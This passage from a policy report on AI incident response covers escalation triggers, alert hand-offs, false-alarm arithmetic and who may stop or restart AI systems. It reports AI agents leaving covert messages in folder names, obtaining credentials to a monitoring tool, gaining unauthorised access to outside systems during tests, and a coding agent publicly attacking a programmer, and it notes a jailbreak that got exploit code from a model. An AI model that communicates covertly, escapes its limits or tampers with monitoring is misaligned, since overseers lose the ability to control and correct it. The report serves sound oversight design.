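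7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? If so, issue an alert. If not, discard.

An alert means sharing information or offering help without a full international response. Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

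| Incident | Result | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for spying | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Spread across borders, with deaths |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns | Escalate | Combined severity |
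| A Russian network planted false news for AI models to learn | Escalate | Severity |
| Moltbook exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Near miss |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not alert police about a user who later attacked a school | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

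The researchers also varied details of the cases to see when the result would change. For instance, if AI had demonstrably helped produce the ricin, the plot would have gone straight to escalation.

They compared their framework with existing law, mainly the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and identified four design patterns that make rules miss incidents. A rule that requires confirmed harm takes effect too late when a model is stolen. A rule that assesses each incident alone misses harm that builds up over thousands of conversations. Legal definitions can be impossible to apply in a hurry. Finally, a rule written for events that start and stop doesn't fit a continuing condition. The full paper of April 2026 lists the first three as patterns and treats the continuing condition as a separate finding, while a shorter workshop version counts all four as patterns.

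This kind of walkthrough is a good way to find wording that doesn't work, and the researchers found some in their own framework. Their severity scale measures deaths, financial losses and damage well, but it has no good way to score distress or humiliation, or to account for whether the victims are children. Drafters can avoid both problems by including examples of psychological harm at each level and moving an incident up a level when it affects children.

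However, the trial is weak evidence that the framework works. The people who wrote the criteria also chose the cases and scored them, with hindsight and no deadline. Their scores are sometimes inconsistent. Psychological harm from chatbots gets a 3 in one part of the paper and a 4, the threshold for escalation, in another. The scores for the Grok images vary in the same way. The same people recommend that no field be out of scope, yet they discarded the Israeli case because it is military.

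None of the ten real incidents met an immediate condition, so the trial offers little evidence about the unconditional triggers that the researchers recommend most strongly. The trial also included no routine faults, so it can't show how often the framework would raise a false alarm. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are too few and that other assessors might judge them differently, and they call for exercises with outside participants. A company testing its own triggers should also include ordinary days among its test cases.

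### Failures that nobody listed

Fixed triggers cover only what somebody thought of in advance. In July, OpenAI's agents left messages in folder names, a method no drafter would have listed. A trigger can cover unforeseen methods if it describes the boundary agents must not cross and leaves out how they might cross it. For example, "Agents in separate runs exchange messages" covers notes on a server, folder names and any other channel the agents try. But a condition that broad is harder for software to check, so somebody still has to decide which signs to look for, and may choose the wrong ones.

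The usual reply is that anyone may also escalate on judgement. WHO's rules combine a fixed list with judgement. Besides listing four diseases, the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* applies the four questions to any event of potential international concern, "including those of unknown causes or sources", so a new disease can still lead to a notification.

However, judgement is a poor substitute for fixed triggers. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone forbade the May team to raise the alarm, yet the leaders in July never heard about it. In public health, Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* that more prescriptive criteria and training for the people who report could improve reporting. Both findings favour fixed triggers for every failure a drafter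 can foresee, and judgement for the rest.

A fixed threshold can also discourage people from using their judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that before the school shooting in British Columbia, OpenAI closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not contact the police, because the case didn't meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Their own framework excludes the case at the first question because AI didn't cause the attack. A company should leave the question of causation out of its internal triggers, because its systems may be the first to detect a danger they didn't create.

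The agreement should therefore state that no one should stay silent about an incident just because it falls below a threshold, and that judgement can add a hand-off but cannot cancel one that a fixed trigger requires. Reporting "I don't understand what this agent is doing" should be enough to oblige the named person to respond. Each time someone hands off an incident on judgement alone, the company should consider whether to add a new trigger, because an annual review would be too slow for agents that can change their methods within days.

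## Getting the alert to someone who can act

Even when a trigger requires someone to pass an incident on, the alert can go unanswered. It may reach a phone on silent, or a shared inbox where everyone assumes a colleague has replied. A hand-off procedure prevents this by making one person responsible for the incident at every moment.

### From the page to a new owner

1. Page a named person, using a channel that keeps ringing until they answer. Email and group chats don't do this.
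2. Require an acknowledgement, in which the person confirms that they have received the incident. They don't have to agree yet that it is serious.
3. If no acknowledgement arrives within a few minutes, page a deputy who has the same powers.
4. Transfer the evidence, including the logs and any access the receiver needs to read them.
5. Record who now owns the incident, and from what time.

The sender remains responsible until step 5. If the sender is software, the agreement should name a person who is responsible for pages that nobody acknowledges.

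Suppose the refund agent's payments over an hour pass £5,000 at 02:10, and the monitoring software pages the supplier's duty manager, who is asleep. At 02:13 the software pages the deputy, who acknowledges at 02:14. The contract gives the supplier ten minutes from the first page, so the deputy has six left to decide whether to cut off payments. If the deputy doesn't answer either, an automatic stop should take over.

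### What the receiver needs to know

With six minutes left, the deputy can't start by searching through logs. The page itself should answer four questions.

| Question | Answer for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| What happened? | 84 refunds worth £5,040 since 01:15, 71 of them to the same three bank accounts |
| What is still running? | The agent, which issues a £60 refund about every 40 seconds |
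| What can be stopped? | Payments alone, or the whole agent |
| What would stopping cost? | Without payments, about 30 customers wait until morning for a refund. Without the agent, nobody answers complaints overnight. |

The agent is paying out about £90 a minute, so using all six minutes would cost about £540. Cutting off payments would delay a few refunds. Most people could make that decision half awake, but only because somebody had worked out both of those consequences in advance.

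The page should also list earlier alerts and sightings involving the same system, information that OpenAI's leaders lacked in July. The evidence has to be stored where the agent can't reach it, since OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a good monitor can overwhelm its users with false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, and ten of them contain a real incident. Its monitor catches 90% of real incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions.

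- Real alerts: 10 × 90% = 9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000
- Total: about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real

Reading every alert at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours a day, which is the full working day of 21 people. If the company employs only five, they can read 240 alerts a day, and if they choose at random they will see about two of the nine real ones. The company would then catch about 20% of incidents, even though the monitor flags 90% of them.

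A monitor that caught all ten incidents would therefore do little for this company. Halving the false-alarm rate would save 83 hours a day.

The company could instead add a second filter, perhaps a slower and more expensive AI model that reads each flagged session in full. Suppose it forwards 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| | Monitor alone | With second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people receive each day | 1,009 | 58 |
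| Share that are real | 0.9% | 14% |
| Hours of reading | 168 | 10 |
| Real incidents missed, out of 10 | 1 | 1.9 |

Two people could handle this load, but the company now misses nearly twice as many incidents before anyone reviews the alerts. These misses may not be random. A filter that classifies forbidden internet access as harmless will dismiss every case of it, even if the filter is accurate on average. Alerts from unconditional triggers should therefore skip the filter and go straight to a person.

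The 5% figure also needs checking. Developers should test the filter on harmless sessions that the first monitor wrongly flagged, because those are the only harmless sessions it will receive in use. Testing it on ordinary harmless sessions will probably make it look better than it is. Rereading a random sample of dismissed alerts is a weak way to check for missed incidents. Rereading fifty a day would take more than eight hours and turn up a real incident about once every three weeks. Planting known incidents and counting how many the filter dismisses is more efficient.

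Another way to cut the load is to group alerts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Incident Response and Knowing When to Automate* (2021), first published on the security vendor Vectra's blog, recommends having software combine related alerts into one incident, which a person then judges before any automated response begins. The idea is sensible, but the post offers no measurements. If 1,000 false alarms come from 50 faulty web pages, grouping them by page leaves a reviewer about 50 incidents to read. However, a real incident could be missed if the software adds it to a group that a reviewer has already dismissed.

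### How people handle rare alerts and machine advice

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every real incident they read about. Experiments suggest that they often don't, but the best-known experiments come from visual search and medicine, so the exact numbers may not carry over to people who read agent logs.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, as a baggage screener would. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

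The company's monitor is close to that last condition. If its reviewers missed real alerts as often as the volunteers did, they would recognise about 6.3 of the nine. With the second filter, 8.1 real alerts remain and about one alert in seven is real, so reviewers might miss 16% of the real ones and recognise 6.8. The filter would lose about one incident a day, but reviewers would still recognise slightly more incidents overall. This is a rough illustration, but it means a company can't judge a filter only by the incidents it removes.

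People also become less responsive when alerts are repeated. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one the software showed during a patient's visit. The study was observational, so busier or more complicated visits may explain part of the drop.

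A filter that attaches its own verdict can also mislead reviewers, because people tend to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

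Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors whose chatbot advice included deliberate errors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had none.

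Reviewers are likely to quickly dismiss an alert that the filter has labelled "probably harmless". For critical alerts, they should see the evidence and record their own view before they see the filter's label. This takes longer, which is another reason to limit the number of alerts.

### An alert that nobody read

On 11 July 2024 attackers broke into a large US federal agency through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for publishing maps. Four days later the agency's security software detected one of their tools on the server and raised an alert, but nobody saw it. The attackers entered a second GeoServer on 24 July. The agency noticed them only on 31 July, when the software raised alerts about a different server.

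CISA, which helped with the response, reported in September 2025 that the breached agency had not reviewed its alerts continuously. CISA doesn't explain why, so we can't tell whether the staff had too many alerts or nobody was on duty. Either way, a rule requiring someone to acknowledge every alert would have exposed the problem on 15 July, nine days before the attackers reached the second GeoServer.

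The agency's next hand-off, to CISA, was also slow. Its response plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help, although approving an outside responder's access is much easier before an attack than during one. The agency could not give CISA remote access to the tool that collected its logs, and a change control board had to approve CISA's monitoring software before anyone could install it. The agency had not tested its plan for a long time, and CISA thinks a discussion exercise could have revealed these obstacles.

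### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that staff had reviewed whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

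About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police before management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) adds that some of them had recommended a report but leaders overruled them.

The parties dispute who made the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on 30 lawsuits that survivors filed in September. The survivors allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police, and that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him overruled them with the approval of Sam Altman, the chief executive. One plaintiff makes this claim "on information and belief", which means believing it without claiming to know it first-hand.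 Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that Lehane was not involved and that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon.

EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports that an amended complaint of 8 December says leaders rejected the recommendation twice. OpenAI says Altman was not involved and denies acting to protect its image. The court has not ruled on liability and will hear OpenAI's request to dismiss the case in February 2027.

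In these accounts, OpenAI has not said who made the decision, only who did not. An ownership record would have contained the decision-maker's name, the time and the reason. The record itself wouldn't have improved the decision, but people tend to think harder about a refusal when they have to sign it.

The province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, asserting that "one telephone call" to the RCMP, Canada's national police, could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Nobody can know what the police would have done with the information, but they would have had about eight months to act on it.

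OpenAI has since changed its referral rules. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now cover users who pose an imminent risk even if they haven't discussed a target, a method and a time in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police.

The basic test has hardly changed. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still promised to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk" to others. But OpenAI has changed how much evidence it needs to consider the test met. O'Leary's letter also doesn't name who decides, and it sets no deadline beyond a promise to inform the authorities "expeditiously", so it lacks two parts of a binding commitment.

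More flexible criteria will produce more false alarms, and a false alarm can mean that police question someone who only wrote a violent story. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even a tiny error rate would affect many people. The risk of false alarms is a good reason to have trained people review each case, but a weak reason to set the threshold so high that a case that a dozen employees disagreed about never reached the police.

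After the ban, the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning users missed. OpenAI found the account only after the attacker's name became public. Someone should continue to own a case like this after a ban, with a set date for checking whether the person has come back.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Canada may take a step towards such a requirement. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that Bill C-34, introduced in June, would establish crisis protocols for chatbot conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence.

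### Hand-offs between companies

An AI agent may involve three companies: the developer of the model, the supplier that builds and runs the agent, and the customer that uses it. Suppose an updated model makes the refund agent approve claims it should refuse. The retailer notices the complaints and emails the supplier's help desk. The supplier suspects the model and opens a support ticket with the developer, where it joins a queue. The agent keeps paying these claims while the retailer waits for the supplier and the supplier waits for the developer.

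The companies can avoid this by agreeing in advance what each of them can see and stop.

| Company | What it is likely to see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The same fault at many customers | The new version, for everyone |
| Platform (the agent's supplier) | Unusual payment requests | The agent's access to payments |
| Customer (the retailer) | Complaints and missing money | Payments from its own account |

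Here the retailer can contain the harm on its own, so it should do that before it reports the fault. It should then alert both other companies at the same time. If each company took 30 minutes to acknowledge the alert and only then passed it on, the developer would acknowledge it an hour after the retailer raised it. But when several companies receive the same alert, each can assume that another is dealing with it. The agreement therefore has to name one lead, who stays responsible for the incident until a named person at another company accepts it. An automatic reply from a help desk doesn't count as acceptance.

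Experts see this as a gap worth closing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identified and ranked ways to improve AI security with help from more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere. Response playbooks suited to AI supply chains came third for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects expert opinion and doesn't show that such playbooks work.

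An alert can also come from an outsider who has no contract naming a contact. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face spent days looking into parts of the same attack without knowing it. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that CISA's response to its own data breach in 2026 was delayed because the agency was ready to receive reports about other organisations' breaches but not about its own weaknesses. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian, had to make an extra effort to get CISA to respond. A company that runs AI agents should publish an address for reports from outsiders and page the duty manager when a credible one arrives.

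## Deciding who can stop, overrule and restart a system

Suppose the deputy cuts off the refund agent's payments at 02:16, which is a stop. At 09:00, after an angry call from the retailer, the supplier's head of sales wants the payments back on. Reversing the deputy's decision would be an override, and turning the payments on again would be a restart. In the afternoon, engineers finish a new version of the agent, and the safety officer vetoes its release until someone has tested it. That decision can wait for a meeting because the new version isn't running yet.

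Agreements often grant "authority over the system" without separating these four powers. If the contract lets any director overrule the duty manager or deputy, the head of sales can restart the payments alone, whatever the restart clause requires. A drafter can prevent this by adding that overruling a stop counts as a restart and needs the same approval. Overruling a decision to leave a system running is another stop, so it needs no special rule.

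### Who might hold each power

| Holder | Power that suits them | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | Stopping | Is at the controls and sees the logs first | May not know what a stop costs customers |
| Incident lead | Stopping; one of two approvals for a restart | Knows most about the incident | Wants it to be over, and may have misjudged it earlier |
| Safety officer | Blocking a release; the other approval for a restart | Has no launch date to meet | May owe their job to the chief executive |
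| Chief executive | Overruling a decision to keep running | Can accept a large loss on the company's behalf | Hears late and second-hand |
| Board | Blocking a major release | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets too rarely to help in a live incident |
| Customer | Stopping its own use | Bears the loss and needs nobody's permission | Can't judge whether the supplier's repair works |
| Government | Ordering a stop that a company refuses to make | Can act for people outside the contract | May know little about the system |

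Anyone authorized to stop a system also needs a working tool for doing so. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. With such a tool, nearly all of a delay like OpenAI's on 19 July would be time people spent deciding whether to intervene.

### One person to stop, two to restart

A sensible default is that any one authorised person may stop a system, but two must agree to restart it. The restart rule is stricter because restarting wrongly can repeat the harm, while an unnecessary stop usually loses some time and money.

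Suppose any one of three people may stop the refund agent, and each misses a needed stop 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But wrong stops become more common. If each person wrongly stops the agent on 1% of harmless alerts, at least one of them does so on 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Requiring agreement reduces wrong stops but increases missed ones.

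| Rule for stopping | Needed stops missed | Harmless alerts that lead to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of three may stop | 0.8% | 3% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

Letting any one person stop the agent, instead of requiring two people to agree, is easier to justify when more of the alerts need a stop. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 alerts do. Letting one person decide then prevents about 10 missed stops and causes about 290 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a missed stop does at least 30 times as much harm as a wrong one. If 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts need a stop, the ratio falls to about three.

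The refund agent probably passes even the stricter test. It was losing £90 a minute, so delaying the stop from 02:10 to 08:10 would cost £32,400. A wrong stop would make about 30 customers wait until morning, so the rule would save money unless each delay cost the retailer more than about £36. A hospital's triage system might fail the test, because a wrong stop could hurt patients. In that case, one person could be allowed to take a smaller step, such as sending every case to a nurse, while switching the system off would require two people.

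By the same arithmetic, requiring two people to approve a restart makes an unsafe one less likely. If they judge independently and each wrongly approves 20% of unsafe restarts, both will approve only 4% of them. If they disagree, the system stays stopped until a person named in advance decides. The person who stopped the system may be one of the two, but the agreement shouldn't require this, or the system could stay off because one engineer is on holiday.

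### Why three people can make the same mistake

The 0.8% figure depends on people making errors independently. In practice, they often read the same dashboard, work for the same manager and hear the same confident colleague call the alert a glitch.

Suppose the dashboard fails to show what the agent is doing in 10% of incidents, so everyone misses the needed stop. In the remaining 90%, each person independently misses about 11%, so their overall miss rate is still 20%. All three miss the stop about 10.1% of the time, more than 12 times the rate if all their errors were independent. Adding a fourth person who uses the same dashboard would barely help, because all four would still miss it just over 10% of the time.

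Adding a different source of information helps more. The retailer's payments manager, who watches the bank account, can notice a loss that the supplier's dashboard doesn't show. The two people who approve a restart should likewise check different things. One could confirm that the engineers have found the cause, and the other that the controls would catch a repeat. If the second person only reads the first one's summary, the second approval adds no independent check.

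### Reactor operators

Nuclear plants have long let junior staff at the controls shut down the reactor. A 1976 US industry standard, endorsed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives reactor operators the authority and responsibility to shut a reactor down if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. They don't need to ask the plant manager. Before the reactor returns to power, the plant must work out why it shut down and determine that it can run safely.

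The second half of that rule was the weak point at the Salem plant in New Jersey, according to the NRC's Generic Letter 83-28. On 22 February 1983, an automatic signal should have shut down one of the reactors. An operator shut it down by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff didn't notice that the automatic system had failed, and they restarted the reactor. Three days later the automatic system failed again, and an operator had to shut the reactor down about 30 seconds after the signal. The NRC then required plants to describe how they review unplanned shutdowns and who has the authority to decide that a restart is safe.

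When OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, the people who approved the restart did not know everything that had gone wrong, as at Salem. The precedent is limited because reactor operators hold licences and rehearse emergencies on simulators. A duty manager at a software supplier may have neither a licence nor such practice, and someone who has never practised stopping a system is less able to make use of the right to do so.

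### What AI companies' frameworks cover

The large developers publish frameworks that set out who decides whether a model is safe enough to develop or release. These frameworks mostly specify the power to block, and are vaguer about live incidents.

| Company | Who decides about models | Who else can intervene | Live incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in some cases | Separate compliance framework |
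| OpenAI | Leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Board and its safety committee | Separate incident response plan |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | Not specified in the approval procedure | Procedure concerns models that near dangerous capabilities |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and board oversight | Procedure concerns decisions to deploy |

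Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risks from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints part of the board, must also approve. This gives them a veto when Anthropic relies on the argument that a company in a race would find most tempting. The decision procedure doesn't state what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

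OpenAI's safety specialists have less formal power. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI made that committee independent in 2024, it gave the committee and the full board the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. A committee of outsiders can use this power before a launch, but would struggle to use it at short notice in the middle of the night.

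The Google DeepMind and Microsoft entries describe the frameworks the companies published in 2025. At Google DeepMind, the councils review and approve a plan once a model reaches an early-warning threshold for a dangerous capability. At Microsoft, executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Both procedures suit decisions that can take weeks.

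For live incidents, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Response teams investigate incidents and contain them if necessary, but the published description doesn't specify which member may order a stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer rule for the most severe monitoring alerts, which assigns the decision to pause to the safety, security and research teams together. Naming three teams makes it more likely that someone responds, but it also lets each team wait for the others unless the internal plan states that any one of them may act. Anthropic covers its response to safety incidents in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

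A framework can also give a company the power to stop without any duty to use it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The current version commits it to delay only in particular scenarios, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model. In other scenarios, customers and regulators have no commitment to hold the company to. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it already had that freedom without the policy.

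### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, which does not always mean switching it off. The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

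When software identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, the Act requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This fits the rule for restarts, where a second person also guards against an action that is hard to undo.

Article 14 leaves it to an agreement to specify how quickly somebody must press the stop button, whether one person may do so alone and who may restart the system. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the retailer would need to put a stop function in the contract. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, but the EU has moved to postpone them, so a drafter should check which date applies.

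### The order that took two models offline

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government used its power to stop an AI model already in public use. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defence partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

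The order did not cover Americans, but they lost access too when it led to a worldwide stop. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this happened because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A drafter should therefore list the partial stops that a system allows, such as by customer, country or tool, and have engineers build the missing ones.

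The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that several weaker models could do the same, and called the order a misunderstanding. The company had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. Outsiders can't tell whether the stop was justified. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons in the days that followed, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out.

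Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards, which is also the right order for an internal stop. The restart went less well, because nobody outside knew what would end the suspension. Anthropic spent about two weeks working with the government and trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests). The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

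Just Security urged the Commerce Department to publish the nature of the threat and the steps needed to deal with it. The same advice applies when a company stops its own system. Whoever stops it should record the reason at once, and someone should then write down the conditions for restarting it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process that is transparent and fair. By August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

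The order left customers without the model for almost three weeks, and pressuring their supplier could not bring it back. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. A contract can specify which model takes over in such a case and who pays for the switch.

### Anthropic's pause and partial restart

Later that summer Anthropic stopped some of its own work. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. An outside evaluator's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, describes what the company paused and what it did before restarting.

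| Paused work on unreleased models | Length | Changes before restart |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | Not stated | Partners had to commit to sealed test environments, explicit limits in every prompt and live monitoring |
| Anthropic's own cyber evaluations | Brief | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
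| Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | A similar classifier; some environments stayed paused for manual review or a newer classifier |

Anthropic's restart was better than OpenAI's in early July. Anthropic closed the route that the models had used, but it also changed how it would detect a repeat and resumed one kind of work at a time. OpenAI took a similar approach after its second, larger stop, deciding separately for each workload whether it could safely resume.

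Still, Anthropic doesn't say who ordered the pause or who approved each restart. It also described the conditions only after meeting them, so a reader can't tell whether it set them at the start or chose them afterward to match what it had finished. The company's April freeze is a clearer example of a binding condition. For about a month, Anthropic allowed no changes to its training environments, and every environment its staff repaired needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

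Two of Anthropic's findings support having a second person approve a restart. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use too long. The search behind the July disclosure also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it only in August, when gathering transcripts for METR to review led staff to records the first search had not covered. A second approver who starts from the raw records might also find evidence that the first reviewer missed.

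### A veto that people dare to use

An engineer with written authority to stop a system that earns thousands of pounds an hour may still be too afraid to do so. That fear would undo most of the benefit of the one-person rule. If it raised each person's rate of missed stops from 20% to 50%, the share of needed stops missed by all three would rise from 0.8% to 12.5%, even if their errors remained independent.

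The usual safeguard is protection from retaliation. Anthropic promises it to staff who report possible breaches of its policy, and lets them report anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Microsoft's framework also protects employees who raise concerns. But halting a profitable system is different from reporting a concern, so an agreement should explicitly protect anyone who stops a system in good faith, even if the stop turns out to be wrong.

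When someone stops a system wrongly, the company also needs to find out why without blaming them. A partial precedent comes from the US aviation regulator, which normally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a programme run by NASA. Reviewers can ask what the engineer saw and what would have made the alert clearer, then correct the trigger or the dashboard. Deliberate misuse would remain a disciplinary matter. Reviewers should also examine some alerts on which nobody acted, because otherwise staff will learn that they can avoid a review by doing nothing.

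An uptime guarantee can also penalise a supplier for stopping a system. If the guarantee is 99.9%, a six-hour safety stop would oblige the supplier to pay the retailer. The contract should exclude good-faith safety stops from the uptime calculation. To keep the supplier from labelling ordinary outages as safety stops, it can require the supplier to record the trigger or reason for each stop when it happens.

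The arithmetic also gives a rough test of whether people feel free to use their authority. If three people each wrongly stop the agent on 1% of harmless alerts, there is only about a 5% chance that 100 such alerts will pass without a wrong stop. A company that has never had a wrong stop may have unusually good staff, but more likely they are waiting for permission. An unannounced drill would show which explanation is right.

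## Setting hard prohibitions and automatic stops

A hard prohibition is a rule that nobody may waive during an incident, even for a good argument. Executives can nearly always make a reasonable case for turning a system back on, and they will often be right. The head of sales who wants the refund agent's payments turned back on at 09:00, for example, can point out that the retailer is angry, the losses have stopped and the engineers think they have found the fault.

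In an illustrative set of 100 requests for an early restart, 90 would be safe and save £2,000 each, and ten would bring the fault back for another night, at a cost of £32,400 each. Granting them all would save £180,000 and lose £324,000, so the company would do better to refuse every request, even though 90 of the refusals would be mistaken. Letting executives decide would save money only if they could identify at least five of the ten unsafe restarts without refusing any safe ones, which is difficult when an angry customer is on the phone and the danger is still hypothetical.

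Each wrong refusal costs money, so a company should keep the list of prohibitions short. It should include only rules that people under pressure will want to break and that rarely need an exception.

### Rules for systems, responders and executives

| Who | May not | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Widen its own permissions | Its other limits stop working if it can grant itself more access |
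| AI system | Resist or delay a shutdown | People need to be able to stop it when its judgement is what has failed |
| Responders | Delete or alter logs | Nobody can reconstruct the incident without them, and the person deleting may have caused it |
| Responders | Lower a severity rating alone | A lower rating can cancel pages and deadlines, and a tired person wants to go back to bed |
| Executives | Order a restart before the agreed checks | They hear most from the people who are losing money |

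A single responder may still raise a severity rating, because the worst likely result is that someone is paged unnecessarily. If the logs contain personal data, responders can restrict who reads them and wait until the incident is over to delete anything. The company can change these rules through its usual procedure, but no change should take effect while an incident is open.

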